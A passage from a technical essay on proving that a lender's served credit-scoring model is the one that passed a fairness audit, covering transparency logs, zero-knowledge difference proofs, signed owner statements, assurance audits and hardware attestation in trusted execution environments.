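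Preventing the trick with h₁ and h₂ requires a different rule, that each service may have only one active entry. A SCITT operator could make this a condition of registration and reject a second active entry for the same subject. But the issuer chooses the subject's name, so the lender could register "Loans" and "Loans Plus" as separate services. The name should be something applicants can see for themselves, such as the web address where they apply. SCITT also allows any number of independent logs, so a regulator would have to designate one, or readers would have to search them all.

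Neither rule prevents a lender from choosing among honest models before it registers one. Chou and colleagues trained at least 2,398 models on each of four public datasets, varying ordinary choices such as the type of model and the random seed. They kept those whose error in predicting probabilities was within 1% of a reference model's. For 48.5% of 200 German credit applicants and 12.8% of 1,899 applicants for American home-equity credit, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. Requiring the models to do well on further measures, including one of group fairness, lowered these figures to 35.0% and 9.3%.

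Reversing these decisions may take different models for different applicants, so a lender could not reverse them all at once. But it could pick a model that rejects one particular person, perhaps someone who is suing it. That model may well pass commit-sample-prove, because it is accurate and fair on average. To prevent this, the lender would have to register, before training, the models it will try and the rule for choosing among them. Chou and colleagues found no sector whose rules require this, and doubt it suits services that firms constantly redesign.

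### Ending and replacing an entry

If the lender changes even one weight in its last decimal place, the hash changes completely. The old certificate remains valid only for the old model. The lender should then close the old entry and open a new one, leaving the audit result blank until there is a new proof. This applies to any change in the committed files, even if the law would not require a new assessment. It also applies if the lender rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run, unless the audit or an attested conversion covers the rounded version.

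Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log, so an owner withdraws one by adding another. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that an issuer who learns of a change register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. But the inclusion proof in the old receipt still verifies, and anyone can check it without contacting the log. A lender that withdrew its March entry in June could therefore keep showing applicants the March receipt. To detect the withdrawal, applicants have to search for later entries under the same subject, or rely on someone who does. Expiry dates would also help. If each entry expired after 30 days, the lender would have to keep renewing it, and an old receipt would soon be useless.

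A certificate can also lapse while the model stays the same. In Imamura's design, if someone finds a flaw in the hardware that ran an audit, the hardware maker revokes the affected version and the developer must run the audit again. A bug in zero-knowledge proof software would call for a similar step.

The simplest way to restore coverage after a change is to produce a new proof for the new model. The computation may be manageable, but the lender has already seen the old audit records, so the auditor also has to collect new ones. If the lender retrains every week and each audit uses 10,000 records, the auditor would need to collect 520,000 new records a year.

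### Proving that the new model is close to the audited one

A lender that makes only small updates might prefer to prove that they are small. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, developed zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. The verifier holds a commitment to the old weights W₀ and another to the new weights W\*. The owner proves that the difference D = W\* − W₀ stays within a stated limit, without revealing either set of weights. For each matrix of weights, the limit can take one of these forms:

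- **Norm.** The square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank.** D is the sum of at most r simple matrices, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, produces changes of this form.
- **Sparsity.** At most k weights change.

The proofs are short because the verifier makes random checks instead of inspecting every weight. For the rank limit, the owner encodes D and its claimed parts as polynomials and commits to them, and the verifier checks at a random point that the parts match D. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a false claim about a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

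Shang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a language model of 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. Generating the proof took 6.2 minutes on one processor core. The proof was 1.7 megabytes and took 10.5 milliseconds to check. When they lowered the permitted rank from 8 to 4, the verifier correctly rejected all 48 matrices. The prototype simulates one of its cryptographic components, so a real system may be slower.

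The norm check looks weaker than Shang and colleagues claim. It gives every entry of D a random sign, adds them up, and repeats this m times. The proof passes if no total exceeds ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)) in size, where δ is the tolerated chance of error. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, as in their experiments, this threshold is about 4.4ε. If the owner changes a single weight by 4ε, every total is 4ε or −4ε, so the proof passes even though the change is four times the limit. Under their theorem, the maximum should be about 1.35ε, but they derive this by treating an upper bound on a probability as a lower bound. They also report that the check rejected 498 of 500 evenly spread changes of 1.5ε, whereas the published threshold should reject only about one in eight. Limiting the average of the squared totals would give a much tighter check.

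Even a perfect proof that the new weights are close to the committed ones does not show that the fairness certificate still holds. The rank and sparsity limits do little to help, because they do not restrict how large the changes are. For example, a scoring model may have a single weight for years of unbroken employment. By changing only that weight, the lender could turn down many more women than men among applicants who had taken time off for children, and still satisfy a sparsity limit of k = 1.

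A norm limit can preserve fairness if the original audit left enough margin. Shang and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions, the output changes by at most Lε, where L measures how strongly it can respond to changes in the weights. For the lender, this means that only applicants whose old score lay within Lε of the cut-off can receive a different decision. Let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of the two groups in that band. Each approval rate then moves by at most its group's share, so for the old model h and the new model h\*:

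Δ(h\*, S) ≤ Δ(h, S) + b₀ + b₁

The lender's original gap was 0.03 and its threshold 0.05, so the new model is sure to pass if b₀ + b₁ is at most 0.02. That allows five of the 500 women and five of the 500 men to be in the band. The lender could prove these counts in zero knowledge during the original audit. The bound holds for every model within the limit, including one the lender chose after studying the audit data, so this method needs no new records.

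Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be conservative, and for a deep network L may be so large that the band set by Lε contains every applicant. They do not test whether any audited property still held after their GPT-2 update. Ten successive updates of size ε can also move a model 10ε from the one that the auditor tested, so the distance in each proof should be measured from the last audited model.

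Properties that concern one person are even more fragile. Chou and colleagues edited the parameters of credit-scoring and other models to reverse a chosen person's decision while leaving all the other scored predictions unchanged. They could do this for all but one person in their validation data. A difference proof would have to set a very tight limit to exclude such edits.

For most owners, a fresh proof is the safer choice. Where a measure based on parameters is acceptable, as in FairZK, a fresh proof needs no new audit records. A difference proof makes sense for frequent, small updates to a model that passed its audit comfortably and whose L has a useful known bound. In other cases, a difference proof can still show an auditor what kind of change the owner made, which may help the auditor decide how soon to test again.

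### Registered models and running models

Lender B, which certified h but serves g, could fill in every item in the table, sign the entry, obtain a receipt and renew it on time. Its entry would look just like that of lender A, which serves h. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, and that issuers can make false statements intentionally or by mistake. The log still increases the risk for lender B, because lender B cannot delete or backdate what it signed. If an employee or a court-appointed inspector later finds g on the server, the entry becomes evidence against the company.

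## The owner's statement that the served model is the committed one

The simplest way to connect the log entry to the loan service is an owner attestation, a signed statement from the lender about which model it used to decide applications during a given period. When the lender registered its commitment, it announced the model it meant to use. The attestation covers what ran, so an inspector can compare it with the lender's records.

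### A statement for the lender

Suppose the lender decided 100,000 applications between April and September 2026. Its statement might read:

> This statement covers all decisions on personal loans from 1 April to 30 September 2026, for customers who applied on our website or through a broker. Our log entry of 1 March 2026 lists both web addresses and contains the commitment, the string com, which covers the model's weights, cut-offs, filters and serving code. The committed model decided 97,000 of 100,000 applications (97%). Of the other 3,000, a trial of a newer model decided 1,000, a backup rule decided 1,600 during outages, and our staff overruled the model in 400. Each server recomputed the commitment from its own files whenever it started, and we counted decisions from the application log. We will close the log entry before changing any committed item, and correct this statement within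 five working days of finding an error. The chief risk officer signs this statement for the company.

If the lender described the service only as "our credit platform", it could leave out the brokers' customers without them noticing. The lender gives the commitment string because a product name alone would not identify the weights, just as it would not in a certificate.

The owner's statement needs to give the start and end dates of the period it covers. *AT Section 101*, a standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, describes a written assertion as identifying what it presents and the "point in time or period of time covered". If a lender says only that it "uses" the committed model, an applicant refused in June cannot tell whether the statement covers that decision.

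If the statement omitted the share of traffic, the lender could truthfully say that it used the committed model even if that model decided only one application in ten. The remaining 3% of decisions can widen the approval gap by up to the share of women's applications they cover plus the share of men's, as with the applicants near the cut-off after a small update. If the committed model's own gap is 0.03 and something else decided 3% of each group's applications, the gap among all decisions could be as large as 0.09, above the audit threshold of 0.05. The lender can remove most of this uncertainty by reporting how many women and men it approved within each exception. It should also tell any applicant who asks whether her application was an exception.

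Company statements often contain a qualification that weakens them. In a report on its controls, Mango (2026), a supplier of software for accountancy practices, confirms its description "to the best of our knowledge and belief". Managers could honestly sign that sentence without ever having looked at their servers. The lender's statement therefore includes the basis for its claim, and whoever signs it should have the authority to find out which model ran.

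### What the signature proves

The lender signs the statement with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this text, because nobody else can feasibly produce one and the check fails if anyone later changes 97% to 99%. The reader still needs a reliable source for the lender's public key and a log receipt to show that the statement existed by a certain date.

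The signature does not show that the statement is true. Lender B can sign the same text while serving g, and the check will succeed. But the signature makes it hard for lender B to deny having made the statement.

### Liability

Whether lender B is willing to sign a false statement depends partly on what it stands to lose. Let G be its profit from serving g, p the chance that someone finds out, and L the cost to it if they do, including fines, damages and lost customers. A lender that cares only about money will lie if G is greater than pL. If G is $2 million and L is $10 million, lying pays if p is below 20%.

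A precise statement raises L because a court can check its dates and figures against the facts, whereas a lender can explain away a vague slogan as advertising. How much it raises L depends on the country's law. The EU's declaration of conformity likewise makes the provider of a high-risk AI system responsible for a written claim about it. Liability does little to deter a lie that nobody can discover, so p matters as much as L. Good records and outside inspection raise p.

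### How auditors test a company's assertion

Accountants already check statements of this kind. A company that outsources its payroll needs to know that the payroll firm's controls work, and one auditor's report can serve all of the firm's customers. In an attestation engagement, the firm's management makes a written assertion, and an independent auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets the rules for such reports in *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (republished by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants in 2022). The firm must agree to give the auditor all relevant records and unrestricted access to its staff. If it later refuses to provide the written assertion, the auditor withdraws or, where the law forbids that, declines to give an opinion.

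Some firms objected to making an assertion. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2009) records that the board sent its draft to 37 service organisations, of which five replied and three opposed the assertion. They argued that it would add little, since the auditor would apply the same criteria without it, and they saw it as an attempt to shift liability onto them without cutting audit fees. They also doubted that any one person in an international company could accept responsibility for it. Another respondent expected the assertions to be boilerplate.

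The board kept the requirement because an assertion makes the firm explicitly accountable to its customers, but it removed any suggestion that an individual must sign in their own name. It also required the firm to have a reasonable basis for its assertion. The auditor's work does not count as that basis, so the lender could not sign first and rely on the auditor to find out what its servers had run.

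American auditors can also work without an assertion. *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020), issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), introduced the direct examination, in which the auditor measures the facts itself. An applicant could learn from such an examination which model ran, but she would have no statement to hold the lender to.

ISAE 3402 distinguishes two types of report. In a Type 1 report, which covers a single date, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the firm's description of its system is fair and whether its controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report covers a period, ordinarily at least six months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout. It must also describe the auditor's tests and their results.

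One such control for the lender might be a deployment script that refuses any model that does not match the commitment. A Type 1 report dated 30 September would show that the script was in place and suitable for its purpose on that date, but the lender could have bypassed it all summer or remove it on 1 October. An applicant refused in June needs a Type 2 report for April to September, which would cover the summer. The auditor has no duty to keep checking after signing the report, so the lender's own promise to report changes has to cover the following months.

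American auditors use the same two types in SOC 2, the AICPA's scheme for reports on information systems. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, says that Type 2 reports commonly cover 12 months and advises readers of a Type 1 report to ask why the company chose that type.

A SOC 2 report need not mention the model. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An earlier edition, *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), lets management adapt the detailed points that auditors consider under each criterion. A lender could therefore earn a clean Type 2 report on its passwords and backups while serving g. ISAE 3402 is no more suitable, because it covers only controls relevant to customers' financial reporting.

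The lender should instead ask for an opinion on its statement about the model. An examination can result in an opinion on whether an assertion "is fairly stated", according to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the American rules. The PCAOB's *AT Section 601* sets three conditions for examining a claim of compliance: the company accepts responsibility, evaluates its own compliance, and has or can develop enough evidence to support that evaluation. The lender also needs permission to publish the result. Auditors address ISAE 3402 reports only to the firm's customers and their auditors, and might likewise exclude applicants from the intended readers of a report on the lender.

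### Records that an auditor would sample

An auditor of the lender's statement would want at least these records:

- release approvals, with the hash of each model and the names of the people who built and approved it;
- the deployment history, showing which files went to which server and when;
- server start-up logs, with the commitment that each server recomputed;
- past routing settings, which determine where applications went;
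- the decision log, with the time, server, model, score and outcome for each application;
- records of outages, trials and staff overrides;
- the letters that applicants received.

The names on the approvals matter because an engineer who can approve a model, deploy it and edit the logs can falsify the whole record alone. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own changes. A sample opinion in ISAE 3402 criticises a fictional company for changing its programs without independent review.

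The auditor can test the 97,000 decisions attributed to the committed model by drawing a random sample and tracing each decision back through the server to the approved files. If a share q of the decisions came from another model, and the records show it, the chance that a sample of n misses them all is about (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. For q = 1%, a sample of 60 would miss them all more than half the time, and the auditor would need a sample of about 300 to bring the chance down to 5%.

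Under ISAE 3402, if the auditor cannot test a sampled item by the planned procedure or a suitable alternative, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation. The lender therefore gains nothing by losing logs that would show a deviation. The auditor must also report every deviation in a Type 2 report, even after concluding that the control worked overall.

In a hypothetical mismatch, the release approvals show one model for the whole period, but server 7 recomputed a different commitment when it restarted on 14 June. The deployment history shows that an engineer had restored the server from a February backup, and the decision log shows that it handled 2,100 applications before the next restart. The statement therefore overstates the committed model's share by about two percentage points, and the auditor would have to check whether other servers used the same backup. A different commitment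 can also have an innocent cause, such as a rounded copy of the weights.

An auditor who samples only from the decision log will miss some mismatches. If the lender sent 103,000 letters but logged 100,000 decisions, the other 3,000 letters came from a source the log doesn't record. The auditor should therefore also sample from the letters and check that each has a matching log entry.

Tracing works only if the records are accurate, and lender B could write "h" beside every decision, even those made by g. Franzese and colleagues require that an audit prevent the provider from falsifying its query records. An auditor with confidential access to h can rerun it on stored applications and compare the results with the letters. This reveals the use of g wherever the two models disagree, unless the lender has also altered the stored applications. The auditor can check for such changes by asking some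 applicants for their own copies.

Automation can reduce the sampling. Computers apply the same rule each time, so under ISAE 3402, evidence that an automated control exists can count towards showing that it worked throughout the period, provided that the firm also controls changes to its programs. If nobody could alter or bypass the lender's deployment script without leaving a record, testing the script and its change history may reveal more than tracing another hundred decisions.

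The auditor also has to know which parts of the system the lender controls. Many firms rent their servers, and an auditor may use the "carve-out" method, which leaves the hosting company's controls out of the report. If the lender calls another company's model over the internet, it may not know which weights produced the scores. The lender would then need a similar statement from that company.

### Interested parties and honest mistakes

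A statement is far easier to produce than a proof of inference for every decision, and it can cover parts of the served system that such proofs usually leave out, including staff overrides. But it comes from the model's owner, who, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes, benefits from a favourable audit and may need the certificate to sell access to the model. An outside auditor helps less if the owner chooses and pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives.

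Audits can also become boilerplate. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 warning about firms whose SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers who suspect this may now pull about five of a firm's engagements and compare them. Corporate Compliance Insights reported allegations by anonymous former customers that the compliance start-up Delve had fabricated audit reports, and that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve denied fabricating reports, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. A reader of the lender's audit report should look for details specific to that lender, such as the commitment string, the number of decisions sampled and the deviations found.

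An owner's statement can also be false through an honest mistake. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, a manager there could have signed a statement that every request went to the intended servers and believed it. In another sample opinion in ISAE 3402, a company's description says that an automated check on loan payments is in place, but a programming error stops it from working. Having to sign and accept liability may make managers look harder before they sign, but it does not prevent errors that nobody has noticed.

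Start-up logs would catch some of these errors, but the lender's own software writes those logs. An administrator who can replace the model may also be able to replace the program that reports its hash. With remote attestation, the server's hardware makes that report instead.

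## Hardware attestation of the machine that serves the model

On an ordinary server, whoever administers the operating system can read and change everything in memory, including any program that reports which model is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the processor closes off from the machine's administrator. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists its main properties. Software outside the TEE cannot read or change its contents, and the processor encrypts the TEE's memory and protects it from tampering. A remote party can also check that the TEE is genuine and is running a particular program, which is called remote attestation.

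Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects single programs. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The lender could move its loan service into a protected virtual machine with few changes.

Companies usually want a TEE to keep their data from the cloud firm that owns the hardware. The applicant has a different worry, because the lender chooses the software that runs inside the TEE. Attestation lets outsiders find out what that software is, though the lender can still run whatever it likes.

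### The five roles

The IETF architecture for remote attestation divides the work among five roles. For the loan service they would be:

- The attester is the lender's server, which produces evidence about its own state.
- The endorser is the chip maker, which vouches that the key that signed the evidence belongs to a genuine chip.
- The reference value provider supplies the hashes that the server ought to report. This is normally the company that wrote the software, here the lender.
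- The verifier checks the signature and compares the reported hashes with the reference values.
- The relying party is the applicant, who uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the server with her application.

Few applicants will compare hashes by hand, so the verifier would be an app on the applicant's phone or a service run by a regulator or consumer group. It should not belong to the lender. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the weakness of a company's own signed logs as "the witness is also the suspect". A lender that appraises its own evidence and passes on only the result has the same weakness.

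### From boot to a decision

Suppose the lender runs its service in a TDX virtual machine. It publishes the serving code but keeps the weights h and the random number ρ secret. A decision could then proceed as follows:

1. The host starts the virtual machine, and the processor hashes its initial memory before any code in it runs. This hash is the measurement m. Changing one line of code in the image changes m.
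2. The serving code loads h and ρ from disk and computes com′ = H(h ‖ ρ).
3. The serving code generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The applicant's phone connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
5. The hardware signs a report that covers m, com′, the public key pk and the nonce.
6. The phone checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate for the signing key. It checks that m matches the published serving code, that com′ equals the com in the lender's log entry, and that the nonce is its own.
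7. The phone encrypts the application with pk. The TEE decrypts it, runs h and returns an encrypted decision.

In symbols, the report in step 5 is

σ = Sign(sk, (m, com′, pk, nonce))

where sk is the hardware's secret signing key. In practice the serving code packs com′, pk and the nonce into a field of the report reserved for the program's own data.

Lender B, which certified h but wants to serve g, fails one of these checks whatever it tries. If it loads g, the serving code computes a commitment that does not match the log. If it rewrites the serving code to report com whichever model is loaded, m changes. If it reuses an old report from when the server ran h, the nonce is wrong. Lender B could also keep one honest machine to answer the phone's challenge and try to process the application on another, but the phone encrypts the application with the honest machine's key, so no other machine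 can read it.

Sokolov tried some of these attacks on an emulated security chip. When he changed the hash that stood for the model, the signature was still valid but the measurements no longer matched. A replayed report failed the nonce check. The experiment used a made-up hash instead of a real model's, and an emulator offers no hardware protection, so it tested only the protocol's logic.

Step 2 is easy to leave out. Weights are large files that usually load after boot, so a report on the initial memory does not cover them. Sokolov notes that attesting a model version requires measuring the model, and that not all deployments do this. TEEs and security chips have registers for files that load later. Software can add to such a register but cannot overwrite it. Each new file changes its value r to

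r′ = H(r ‖ H(file))

so the final value depends on every file and on the order in which they loaded. Imamura describes how the Linux operating system can keep a list of the files it has opened and record each one in this way. A verifier replays the list and checks that it leads to the signed value. The lender could include its cut-offs and filters among these files.

The commitment in the fairness proof may use a different hash function from the one the server uses for files, because some hash functions take much less computation to prove in zero knowledge. The two hashes will then differ even though the weights are the same. The serving code can solve this by computing both hashes from one copy of the file and putting them in the attestation report. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines an attestation of this kind for datasets that have two different hashes.

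### Attestable Audits: one method for the audit and the service

A TEE can run the audit as well as the service, and an attestation then replaces the zero-knowledge proof. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed three protocols for this. In each, a TEE first boots from a public image, generates a key pair and publishes a report containing the public key. The other parties check the report, then use the key to send their secrets to the TEE.

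The prepare protocol is optional and exists because some TEEs are too small to run the provider's model M. The provider uploads M, and the TEE produces a quantised version M_q, with weights rounded to fewer bits. The TEE hashes both models, returns M_q to the provider and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.

In the audit protocol, the provider uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads its test code and test data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases one aggregate result, R. It then publishes an attestation to a transparency log that is meant to bind R to the hashes of the model and the test. The provider never sees the test data, so it cannot build a model to suit them. Luck and colleagues suggested this as one remedy. In Schnabl and colleagues' printed listing, however, the signed data include the two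 hashes but not R, which the TEE publishes separately. An implementation should also sign R, because otherwise whoever passes on the result could alter it.

In the inference protocol, a new TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own report. The provider uploads its model, and the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a fresh attestation, which covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. If the loan service worked this way, the applicant would have a signed record that the audited model produced her refusal, which she could show to a regulator or a court.

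Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which has no GPU. In it they ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic output. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

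| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times that Schnabl and colleagues give is the ratio between an ordinary processor and the GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 38-token summary, the median length in their test, takes about 20 seconds. Little of this delay comes from the enclave itself, which ran only 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. It cost more than twice as much as the ordinary processor because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining cost difference comes from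 running a language model without a GPU.

The prepare protocol lets the provider audit M_q and then serve M, which is a more serious weakness than its overhead. Schnabl and colleagues allow this on the grounds that the audit of M_q is a valid approximation. But attestation was supposed to tie the audit result to the model that users reach, and here R is a fact about M_q while users receive answers from M. The signed link between the two hashes proves that M_q came from M, but not that the two models behave alike.

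The two models may be similar on average. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the 4-bit model answered 56.2% of questions correctly and an 8-bit version 57.5%, counting only answers that the scoring program could read. But a 4-bit format typically allows each weight only 16 levels within its block, so a vast number of full-precision models round to the same M_q and would receive the same R. A dishonest provider could search these models for one that behaves worse than M_q in some profitable way, and every signature and hash check would succeed.

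The provider can avoid the problem by serving M_q, which the inference protocol also permits. A TEE with a GPU makes the prepare step unnecessary for models that fit in it, because the auditor can test the full model directly.

### What a hash of a secret program leaves out

The applicant's phone compares m with the published serving code. If the lender kept the code secret, the phone could only compare m with a reference value supplied by the lender. Imamura points out that the comparison would then prove only that some program with that hash is running. The program might contain a rule that rejects everyone from one postcode, and the hash would not reveal it.

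If the software is open source and its build gives the same result every time, the verifier can build the program and compute the hash itself. For secret software, Imamura proposes two certificates from TEEs. An attestable build, proposed earlier by Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the secret source code S inside a TEE and certifies that source code with hash h_S produces a program with measurement m_B. An attestable audit runs tests on S inside another TEE and certifies that source code with hash h_S received a given verdict.

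The verifier then has three signed statements to connect:

- the build certificate, with h_S, a hash of the build settings, and m_B;
- the audit certificate, with h_S, the same hash of the build settings, the test configuration and the verdict;
- the running server's own report, with its measurement m.

If h_S and the build settings agree in both certificates, and m_B = m, the running program came from source code that received the verdict. The verifier never sees the code. If the lender audits harmless code and deploys something else, m will not match m_B. If it presents an audit of one program with a build of another, the two values of h_S will differ.

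The builder and the auditor must be open to inspection, or the applicant would have to trust a secret testing program instead of a secret scoring program. How much the verdict establishes also depends on the test. A tool that feeds random inputs to a program can report only that it found no crash in the time allowed, while a formal proof can rule out crashes under stated assumptions. Finally, m_B may not cover everything that runs. If the program uses a library already on the server, an administrator could replace the library without changing m_B, so the server's report has to cover the library separately.

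Secret weights are simpler to handle because they don't need to be compiled. In Imamura's example, a company publishes its server code but keeps its language model's weights private. A TEE with a GPU tests the weights and certifies their hash together with a benchmark score. When the service runs, the server code hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its report. The verifier can trust this hash because it has inspected the code that computed it. It then uses the hash to look up the certified score.

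For the loan service, the fairness proof can replace the audit certificate, since both are about whichever model has a given hash. The proof shows that the model committed to in com passes the parity test, and the server's report shows that the machine has loaded that model. Together they support the first three links in the applicant's chain, if com is also the string in the public log.

Imamura's implementation is much smaller than the design. It runs a security scanner, Bandit, on a Python script inside SGX and signs the findings. Chantasantitam and colleagues went further with PAL\*M, a system for language models that runs on TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It produces an attestation for each operation in a model's life, including fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and answering a question. An evaluation report contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and score, and an inference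 report contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, question and answer. A verifier links the two reports by the model's hash.

With a chain of this kind, a provider can quantise a model, evaluate the quantised version and then serve that same version, so the score applies to the model that users reach. PAL\*M added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, compared with the same TEE without its measurements. The overhead can be higher for large datasets. Computing statistics on a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when PAL\*M hashed each record as the program read it from disk. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing it once added about four seconds.

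### Services that already use attestation

Tinfoil, a company that runs language models in TEEs, attests the weights. Tinfoil (2026) explains that its tool, Modelwrap, hashes them before the server starts instead of leaving the hashing to the serving code. Modelwrap packs the model files into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, the same structure that transparency logs use. Tinfoil puts the tree's 32-byte root into the operating system's start-up settings, which the measurement covers.

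Whenever a program reads a block of the model from disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks the block against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match. The report can therefore cover weights that the machine has not yet loaded. It would also expose a provider that substituted a quantised copy, because the bytes would be different. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

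The checks make loading a model from a fast disk about 80% slower, but the server normally loads the model only when it starts. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed. Building the image for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds.

For a public model, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the roots. If the weights are private, users can only tell that the model stays the same. The lender would still have to connect the root to its fairness proof, for example by having the auditor compute the root from the audited file. The lender should also add a file of random bits to the image, which would serve the same purpose as ρ in the commitment.

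Apple built its service for a different purpose, to keep users' data private when a phone sends a request to a larger model in a data centre. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public transparency log can decrypt it. Apple promises to publish the software images so that researchers can inspect the software the measurements identify. An iPhone thus performs steps 6 and 7 of the loan example automatically.

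Apple's promise to log measurements applies to code. This focus makes sense for privacy, because the code determines where a user's data go. Apple says that "model assets" receive the same integrity protection as the code, which guards against tampering, but it describes no way for users to check which weights produced their answers or whether Apple has changed the model.

In Apple's design, the machines that distribute requests cannot see who sent them or read their contents, so they cannot route particular people's requests to particular servers. Apple introduced this to stop an attacker from steering a victim's data to a compromised machine. In a loan service, it would stop the lender from routing women to h₁ and men to h₂, as long as nothing in the visible part of the request revealed the applicant's sex.

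In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a machine before delivery. Apple again commits to publishing all binaries (the executable software) but does not mention the weights. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the extension was a preview and that Apple's own servers were running in parallel.

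Google's equivalent gives outsiders less to check. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers attest to one another, and Google compares their measurements with its own internal reference values. A server that passes receives a secret key from Google, and a user's device accepts any server that can show it holds this key. Google is therefore both the verifier and the reference value provider, and it also makes the Titan security chip and the AI processors. It publishes hashes of its application software in a ledger, but as of November 2025 it was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google does not list the model's weights among the items it attests or publishes.

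Google also commissioned a review from the security company NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days examining the overall design, the model-serving component and the platform for Google's AI processors. The review excluded the AMD-based TEE platform that other parts of the service depend on.

### GPU support and speed

A small credit-scoring model can run on an ordinary processor, but large language models need GPUs, which must be part of the protected area. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces a signed report about its hardware and firmware. The virtual machine checks that report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. A verifier needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU, because a report on the processor alone would not cover most of the computation.

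GPU TEEs can now combine several GPUs, though Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not yet do so. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with encrypted connections between them. NVIDIA has confirmed that Apple's service on Google Cloud also uses Blackwell GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary runs on a single machine. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced output by less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. Unsuitable software or settings raised the loss to between 30% and 40%. The loss for training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13%.

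The large losses occur because encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU an instruction to start a computation. A language model may need nearly 200 such instructions to produce the next token. When Asad and Grunseid sent them one at a time in a simplified test, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as outside it. When they recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

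An older GPU gave less favourable results. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on a single H100. Confidential mode produced 15.0% fewer tokens per second than ordinary mode for the smaller model and 17.5% fewer for the larger one (ordinary mode produced 17.7% and 21.1% more than confidential mode). They advise companies to reserve 15 to 25% more capacity. The two studies used different software and models, so the newer chip may not account for the whole improvement.

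Both studies measured speed and assumed that the protection worked. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation itself, and Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, a feature that stops a machine from starting unapproved software. Still, the overhead of attested inference on a GPU is now measured in percent, far below the factor of 48 in the Nitro prototype.

### What the applicant still has to assume

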